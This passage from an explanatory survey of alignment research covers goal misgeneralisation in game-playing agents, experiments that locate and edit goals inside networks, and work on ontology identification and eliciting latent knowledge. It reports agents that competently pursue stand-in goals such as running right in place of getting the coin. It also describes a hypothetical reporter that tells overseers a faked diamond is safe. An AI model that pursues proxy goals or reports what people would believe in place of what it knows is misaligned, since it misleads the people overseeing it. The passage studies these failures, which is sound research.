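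All these agents started from scratch and trained on a single game. The people had only a few minutes of practice, but they had a lifetime of experience with moving objects. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title, and it doesn't show how an agent would do after first learning from many games or videos.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can score badly in a changed game because it plays incompetently, or because it goes efficiently to the wrong place. The second case is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

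Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to tell the cases apart. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ:

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_reflex(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if the agent is following a fixed set of reactions d, averaged over possible sets. In both, η is the weight each possibility has before anyone sees the path. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second, it has misgeneralised its goal.

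The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated themselves to represent the different cases. A path that led straight to where the goal used to be was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. A path that mostly wandered at random was about 20 times as probable under the second as under the first. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so in their main experiments they watched what trained agents did.

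In CoinRun, agents were trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was then put in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

An agent that had learned to run right and one that had learned to go to the wall would both behave this way. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so its policy was to move right. But its value function was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin, so the policy and the value function had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

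An agent that runs past coins will still touch many of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap of 3.63 points, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could, even if it wasn't looking for coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

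Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

These results don't conflict with the coin feature that other researchers found in a different CoinRun network. A network can use a visible coin to estimate its chance of success while its policy simply moves the agent to the right.

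An agent can also keep relying on a stand-in that no longer matches the intended object perfectly. In the maze with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used its usual location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

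In another game, the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and earns a reward only for opening chests. Here the stand-in was the keys, which were a means to the goal. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had.

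### Colour, shape and the order of training

When an object has several features, any of them could become the stand-in. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question with many more agents. Each agent learned to reach one object in a small maze, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object, such as a black ring. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents this way, and another 190 with an irrelevant object also in the maze.

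The researchers tested every agent in mazes that contained two objects. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training never required an agent to have consistent preferences between these objects, so the researchers first checked whether it did. They gave each object a score s and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B is

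P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted which object it would reach more often in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy. This figure measures how consistent an agent's preferences were, not how well one can predict them from its training.

On average, shape mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent relied more on colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

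Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage. They also valued the second object's new feature much less than if the objects had shared nothing. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the agents' final preferences considerably.

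### Predicting preferences from training

To explain these effects, Brown and Young simulate training with a model that has only ten changing numbers, compared with 4.8 million weights in the real network. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object's value is

V = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list that marks the object's colour and shape, and w contains the ten numbers that training changes. S is a table, the same for every agent, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent reaches its goal object, when nothing else is in the maze, is

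P = e^V / (1 + e^V)

The simulation repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that increases

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term represents success, and the second favours some randomness, which keeps V from rising without limit. J is highest when V = 1/τ. The best fit has τ = 0.698, so training on an object pushes its V toward 1.43, where P is about 81%.

A simplified version shows why order matters. Suppose that all features gain value equally fast, don't affect each other and start at zero.

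1. The agent trains on a red cross until its value is 1.43. Red and cross each end up with 0.72.
2. It then trains on a red ring. Red already supplies 0.72 of the required 1.43, so only 0.72 is missing, and red and ring each gain 0.36.
3. Red is now worth 1.07, cross 0.72 and ring 0.36.

If the agent now has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, it will tend to choose the cross, even though it trained most recently on a ring. If it had trained on the ring first, the ring would have had the higher value. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning predicts the same effect, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

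In the real fit, the feature strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 each for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red and blue are stronger than diamond, so an agent trained on a red diamond should follow the colour more than the shape. The overall preference for shape over colour is an average over the particular shapes and colours in the study. That may be why Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result with a yellow line, though their network was also different.

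The model has 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents, and it predicted preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. The order does affect preferences, but it accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

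Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it couldn't represent an agent that wants red crosses but is indifferent to other red things and other crosses.

### More levels that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on levels where the stand-in and the intended object do not appear together. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels strengthened the effect.

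Agents don't always learn the intended goal when 2% of training levels separate it from the stand-in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of such levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games: one where the cheese is usually in a corner, one where it is usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed a share of about 1% in the dish game and about 10% in the other two.

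Ordinary training tolerates a stand-in because it maximises the average score, which a few rare levels barely affect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose paying attention to the worst levels instead. They define an agent's regret in a level θ as

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

which is the best achievable return in that level minus the return of the agent's own policy π. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

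min_π max_θ G(π, θ)

The agent that always goes to the corner has a largest regret close to 1, no matter how rare the levels with moved cheese are. A policy within ε of the best possible result on this measure is provably also within ε of the best possible average return on any mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the method for choosing levels always finds the worst ones.

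Choosing the levels with the lowest scores wouldn't work as well as choosing those with the highest regret. Some mazes are impossible to solve, and every agent scores zero on them, so they can't be used to identify an agent's goal. Regret on these mazes is also zero, so a method based on regret doesn't select them.

A program keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on them repeatedly. The researchers tested two such methods. One can store only levels it finds by chance, while the other also creates new levels by making small random edits to stored ones. In the corner game, both methods taught the agent to pursue the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some versions worked with fewer.

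The main difficulty is estimating the best achievable return. When the researchers calculated it exactly, by solving each maze, the method that edits levels worked in all three games at every share above zero. Normally, one has to estimate it from the best return the agent has achieved in the level. In the keys-and-chests game, the levels that separate the goals contain few chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return there by luck. The program then underestimates how much better the agent could do, so it doesn't select those levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling.

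Neither method helped when no training level separated the goals, unless the edits could create such a level. The designers need a way to generate levels without the stand-in, though they don't need to know what it is. They also need a reward that is correct in those unusual levels, where mistakes in the reward are easiest to overlook.

### Choosing between candidate goals

If the new levels supply no reward, training on them can't correct the goal directly. Armstrong and colleagues tried to use unlabelled levels to work out which goals were consistent with the training reward. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with the earlier ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting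 the coin.

A person could then pick the correct candidate by looking at one typical image for each. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate and got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels. A second agent, which pursued the average of the two candidates without any human choice, got it in 65.42%, compared with 55.50% for always moving right. The first agent also turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, so the gain didn't come only from better running and jumping.

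The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and the test covers one game with one well-known stand-in. The human choice helped because one of the two candidates was the intended goal and a person could recognise it in a picture. If both candidates had been stand-ins, choosing between them would not have led the agent to the coin.

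## Does an agent hold its goal as something that can be found and changed?

Armstrong and colleagues' agent had to train for another 100,000 steps after a person chose its goal. If a trained agent stored its goal as a separate variable, someone could overwrite that variable and skip the extra training. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, in several game-playing networks.

### Retargeting the search

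*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed a plan called "Just Retarget the Search" for making advanced AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers would find the system's internal concept of the intended goal, find the internal process that searches for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept.

The plan assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that its search process will accept a new goal. A maze with no loops illustrates the second assumption. A planner could store the goal's coordinates and work out a route from any square, while a table could store the right move for every square. Both would play perfectly. We could send the planner to a new goal by changing two numbers, but in the table we would have to rewrite the move on every square between the old goal and the new one, because the right move changes on exactly those squares.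 If the route between the goals is 30 squares long, that takes about 30 changes, and we have to solve the maze first to know what they are.

Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) argues that training favours planners because it favours compact solutions, and a planner is more compact than the alternatives. A planner can also call itself on parts of a problem. For example, to get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento, but only if it takes the destination as an input.

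In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, readers objected that efficient search depends on shortcuts made for a particular goal. The chess program Stockfish is fast because it has rules for judging who is likely to win, and those rules would be no use for getting as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings and work for many goals. In a maze, preferring squares that are closer to the destination in a straight line helps with most destinations. One critic eventually accepted that a trained program could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

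The critic's position seems more likely for an agent trained on one game with one reward, because such an agent has little use for a goal that can be swapped. The Sokoban agent plans, but all its plans push boxes onto targets. A search process may also be hard to recognise. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that search algorithms vary much more than the usual examples suggest, and that it is unclear which kinds neural networks learn. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth still favoured retargeting the search, but described our poor understanding of abstraction as the main obstacle.

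### The mouse and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* supplied a good network for testing this, a maze-solving mouse that often runs to the top right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines a version trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region.

The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, and was more likely to get it when it was near the corner or near the square where the routes split. Using three such distances, the researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even between routes of the same length, although a planner looking for the shortest route would ignore it. The researchers concluded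 that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

The researchers then looked for the cheese in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. They moved the cheese, looked at pictures of the activations, and found 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese.

The copying experiment described earlier used these same channels. Across 200 mazes, copying them from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases if that other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Because the move sometimes changed even with the cheese in the same place, the channels must also carry some information besides the cheese's location. Averaged over all the squares in a maze, copying them changed the move probabilities by 1.26% with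 the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The averages are probably small partly because the mouse would make the same move at most squares whichever goal it was heading for.

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. In one channel they set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, sometimes ignoring real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

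P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

where t is the number of moves on the direct route and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse makes the right move from square sᵢ. On 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This difference is larger than it looks. If every move has a 0.647 chance of being right, the mouse completes a ten-move route without a mistake 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it does so 2.6% of the time, though in both cases it may also arrive after a detour.

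Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the researchers infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they haven't identified. The edits were also crude, since real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations, while each edit set one number per channel to a value chosen by trial and error. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner.

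Do these channels contain the mouse's goal? They seem to contain the cheese's location, while the tendency to go there lies in the rest of the network. Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it absent, and took the difference:

v = a_with − a_without

Subtracting v throughout the episode made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if there were no cheese. At the starting square this has to happen, because a_with − v = a_without. The same v also worked in a second maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. This result is more informative, because an edit that weakened the pursuit of cheese should work wherever the cheese is, whereas one that hid the cheese should work only when the cheese is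 near its original position. Adding v did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

### Places still to visit

A network that pursues several objects might need a variable that tracks which one comes next. In 2026, researchers looked for such a variable in an agent that plays Heist, where the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The same channels in its network respond to all three keys and the gem, but at different levels.

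The researchers tested whether changing the activation level in one layer would change the agent's target. They built a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. They then added the same number to every activation in that layer.

| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| Late | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
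| Late | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Early | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| Early | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing when the added number was very large or very negative. Adding a single number can therefore redirect this agent more reliably than the researchers' more elaborate edits. But they had to find the right values by trying many, and the red key required a large negative number in one layer and a small positive one in another.

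The researchers found a partial explanation in the activations over whole episodes. Strongly negative regions mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and each region rises to nearly zero once the agent collects the object there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The researchers aren't sure why a negative number sends the agent to the red key.

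In a more direct test, they set the activations for three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided those three arms, whatever was in them. The zeros seem to mark places as finished, so the edit changes where the agent still has to go without changing which kind of object it prefers.

These results come from one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training). The negative regions also appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. The added numbers push activations into states the network doesn't normally reach. In a related experiment on single channels, most successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Zero is within the normal range, so the experiment with the arms is better evidence of how the network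 usually works.

Probes identified the agent's current target in Heist with up to 99.3% accuracy in the layers of image filters. They identified its direction of movement best in a later layer, with 67.3% accuracy. This seems to show that the network stores its goal separately from the means of reaching it, but the target follows from which keys are left on the screen, so a probe could identify it from those keys even if the network had no variable for its goal.

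### New goals from a few weights

Craftax is a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. In a 2025 experiment, the agent received symbols instead of pixels, remembered past observations, and earned a reward the first time it completed each of many tasks. Inspired by Wentworth's proposal, the researcher trained linear probes to identify what the agent was pursuing and compared them with probes on the raw observation.

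Probes on the agent's activations were very accurate, but no more so than probes on the raw observation. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make it clear what to do next. Steering along the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't linearly represent the goals the probes looked for. The failed steering is the stronger evidence, because the probes on the raw observation were already so accurate that probes on the activations could hardly have done better, even if the agent did store a goal.

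Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original agent. Replacing 0.01% to 1% of its 5 million weights was enough to make it do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

The researcher suggests that these weights contain goal-specific reflexes, or immediate responses to particular situations, rather than the agent's goal. Training an agent to gather coal, for example, might just strengthen its existing tendency to mine it when coal is nearby. Each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, and there was no sign of a shared set that could be adjusted to make the agent pursue any chosen goal. The new rewards were also all for things that had been useful in the ordinary game.

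Transplanting only a small number of weights doesn't settle whether the agent holds its goal as something that can be found and changed. If one connection links "cow nearby" to "attack", strengthening it could turn an agent into a dedicated cow hunter, even though the connection contains no plan. The transplant also requires first training a copy on the new goal, so it doesn't avoid the training that retargeting the search was meant to replace.

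### A goal given in words

A language model can receive its goal as text in the prompt, where people can easily change it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the goal inside such a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

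The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the reasoning began. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lay outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%.

The linear probe could hardly have succeeded however the model stored the map, so its failure gives little support to Arghal and colleagues' view that the model stores it nonlinearly. The probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the coordinates. On any grid, it can therefore divide the squares into at most five regions with straight boundaries, one for each label, so it can't reproduce scattered walls. A separate linear probe for each square, like those used for Othello, would be a fairer test.

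The nonlinear probe recovered the approximate positions of the goal and the agent. Depending on the size of the grid, it correctly labelled the goal's square 83% to 99% of the time and the agent's square 72% to 100% of the time, though it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The most likely square for each was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. The probe was worse at finding walls, which is roughly what we would expect from the theory of state abstraction, since the direction of the goal matters for every move and most walls matter for only a few.

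After the model finished reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may no longer need the map once it has chosen a move.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many mistakes therefore come from an inaccurate map and don't show that the model lacks a goal. But averaging their results over grid sizes shows that 86.9% of moves were optimal for the real grid, so the real grid accounts for the moves better than the decoded map does. They attribute this to reducing a blurry map to a single location each for the agent and the goal. A mistaken move could also be right on a slightly different map by chance. Comparing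 each mistake with maps decoded from other episodes would show how much of the 57.9% comes from chance.

The attempt to change the goal inside the model mostly failed. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was in another place. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it answered. One possible reason is that the model can still draw information directly from the grid, so a summary of the grid stored elsewhere may have little influence.

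The goal in the prompt didn't fully determine what the model did either. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do so from reward in the same game.

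### What agents encode about each other's goals

An agent that works with others may need to know their goals as well as its own. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent received the others' positions relative to its own, but not which landmarks they would choose.

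A linear probe on an agent's first hidden layer was 50% to 70% accurate at predicting the landmark where another agent would finish, compared with 33% for guessing. It was more accurate than a probe on the raw observation, so the layer had made the information easier to read. It was also more accurate than a probe on the second hidden layer, which is presumably more involved in choosing the action. The probe beat chance even on the first step.

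This could be a prediction of where the partner will go rather than a variable for its goal. For example, a partner will often go to a landmark near its starting point. A weighted sum of coordinates can't identify the nearest landmark, so a layer that had computed distances could give better predictions than the raw observation without representing anyone's goal.

When agents always trained with the same partners, they also developed habits that reduced their need to track each other. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent with two programs that always went to fixed landmarks. When the only free landmark was the agent's least favourite, the team covered all three in 2% or 3% of episodes, compared with 48% for the original team. The agents had relied on their partners' habits in place of their current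 goals. Shuffling the agents' roles in each training episode largely fixed this, and the researchers used agents trained this way for the probe results above.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a simpler case in which an agent has no reason to represent its partner's goal, because the partner never moves. When two agents trained on Sokoban levels designed for one player, one solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner.

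### Changing a goal or pushing an action

An edit that sends an agent to a new place may have changed the goal the agent pursues, or it may just have made certain moves more likely. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a way to tell these apart in language models. They trained a model to track a state as it read a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the current state without changing the text. If the edit had changed the record, the model should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

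More familiar steering methods gave different results. Shih and colleagues tested one vector that made a model put verbs into the past tense and another that made a different model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change that normally occurs in each network when it does the task. At the normal size they had little effect, and copying in the network's own activations for the task at that layer had almost none. The full-size vectors therefore worked without recreating the state in which the network normally does the task. The study covers only two combinations of model and task, which the researchers chose because steering worked well in them.

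The equivalent test for a game-playing agent is to keep the edit fixed and change the walls. An edit that merely pushes the agent left will fail when the route to the target starts on the right. The +5.5 edit to the mouse does fairly well on this test. The researchers applied it in 100 mazes with different walls, and it raised the probability that the mouse would take the direct route to the chosen square, even for squares far from its usual path. The rest of the network therefore seems to use the edited location to choose a route. The edit is close to changing the planner's coordinates, except that the mouse still tends to head for the corner.

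The Heist results are harder to interpret. Setting an arm to zero had the same effect whatever the arm contained, which suggests that the network uses a variable for places. But in a cross-shaped maze each target lies in its own direction, so keeping the agent out of an arm is hard to distinguish from discouraging movement in one direction. Tests in winding mazes would distinguish them. Adding a number to a whole layer does worse on this test, because the researchers couldn't predict which object a given number would select.

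*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a way to infer an agent's intentions without looking inside it, based on how its behaviour adapts when someone changes the environment. By this test, a CoinRun agent intended to get the coin if it was trained with coins in random places and goes to them wherever they are, but not if it runs past a coin that has been moved. The mouse is a mixed case because it goes to the moved cheese in some mazes but not in others.

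An agent can meet this definition without having a separate goal variable. A table with the right move for every maze and cheese position would adapt whenever someone moved the cheese, yet it would have no goal to overwrite. The Craftax agent may be closer to such a table, with responses to cows and coal that training can strengthen one at a time. Retargeting the search would require a network that accepts a goal it has never pursued, but the edits that worked without further training only sent agents to new locations or to objects they already collected.

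## What follows for goals stated in human concepts?

Researchers had to find where the maze mouse's network represented the cheese's location before they could send the mouse to a new place. Someone who gives an agent a goal in words must likewise find where its network represents what each word refers to. Writers on AI alignment described this problem years earlier, mostly through thought experiments.

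### An agent that makes diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. A goal such as "make people happy" would also raise the question of what happiness is.

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains alignment, describes two difficulties even with this simple goal. We may not know what diamonds are made of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks. Or we may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model of the world. Researchers who study game-playing agents face only the second difficulty, because a game's designers know exactly what a key is.

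The page describes a hypothetical agent that can only consider universes built from indivisible atoms. Its model labels each carbon atom as type 6 and lists the atoms it bonds with. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. Then experiments reveal quantum effects. A person would conclude that carbon atoms have parts, but this agent can't consider that possibility. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

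According to Arbital, a less exotic version of the problem is likely to come first, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds and the old definition no longer matches anything in its model. Something similar happens in small game-playing networks. In Heist, individual channels changed roles between checkpoints, so a goal defined by those channels would have stopped working after more training.

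Updating the definition can also require a decision about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts depends on why somebody wanted diamonds, and the original definition doesn't settle that.

### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a goal over when an agent replaces its model. Suppose the goal is a utility U, a number for each state of the old model. The agent looks for a mapping φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The new utility is then

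U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o|s) U(o)

To choose φ, a program also looks for a mapping ψ in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other. If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions of what action x does, then translating a new state into the old model, applying T₀ˣ and translating back should give nearly the same result as T₁ˣ:

ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ

The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will see.

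In de Blanc's example, the agent models its world as a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor then turns out to have five cells. The table shows the mapping the program found, the resulting utilities, and how the same mapping would translate a goal of standing in the third cell of the old model.

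| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand end translates perfectly because the agent can see when it gets there. The third cell has no exact counterpart. The mapping sends it to the fourth new cell, though someone counting from the left might have wanted the third.

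de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also needs a list of the states in each model, which nobody has for a neural network.

It does show that recoding the variables is harmless, because φ can convert the new variables back into the old ones. Missing variables, however, are a loss. If the new model merges an old state worth 1 with an old state worth 0, φ can at best give the merged state their average, and the agent can no longer aim for the state worth 1.

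### Concepts that may refer to nothing

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces part of the difficulty to people's own models. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. These inferred things are latent variables in a person's model, and the problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to them. Sometimes none do. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and no improvement in the agent's model will reveal what to do about that. "Tree" is more likely to have a counterpart, because trees form a pattern that helps predict what one will see. An alien with a very different model could notice that pattern too.

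Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, they may rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without. The AI could then infer that people only object to genocides that appear in the news. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices don't show how much they value things those choices can't affect. Recordings of a person playing the maze game wouldn't show whether the player cared about the flower bed if no route went near it.

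### What the model holds and what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. The video looks as good when a plan replaces the diamond with a fake as when it protects the diamond. But to predict the video correctly, the network may have had to represent the fact that the diamond would be gone. The aim is to extract that information from the network. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model and a human's, and says it is closely related to ontology identification.

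The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the first network's activations. People supply the answers for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two very different reporters would do perfectly on these cases:

- The direct translator reports what the model holds. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
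- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

When a thief openly carries off the diamond, the translator and the simulator both report that it's gone. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it's there. Nobody can label such cases correctly by watching the video, so they aren't in the training data. If people mislabel some cases, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

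The report considers several ways to make training favour the translator, and gives a counterexample to most of them. Penalising complexity might work if the translator only needs a short mapping between the AI's model and a person's. But that mapping may grow with the size of the AI's model, while the simulator only has to contain the person's model.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. But if a thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether that's true, so a bad reporter could answer before the translator.

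A probe is a simple reporter, and games are a good place to test whether it tracks what is in the game or what a person would believe from the screen, because its labels can come from the game's memory instead of a person's judgement. For example, an agent with a memory could watch someone replace a key with an identical decoy, look away and look back. A researcher could fit a probe only on ordinary levels and check whether it reports a key. If it does, the probe may be following what the current screen would lead a person to believe. If a second probe, fitted with decoy levels included, can distinguish the decoy from a real key, then the information was available in the agent's activations and the first probe missed it.

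### When translation is guaranteed

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts. If that is true, an agent that models the world well should already have something close to our concept of a key. Arbital's diamond article, copied on LessWrong as *ontology identification*, describes the hope as finding "diamond" already listed among the categories in the agent's best model.

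Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this has to happen. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob's uses Λᴮ. The theorem involves three conditions:

1. The models agree on the observations: they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
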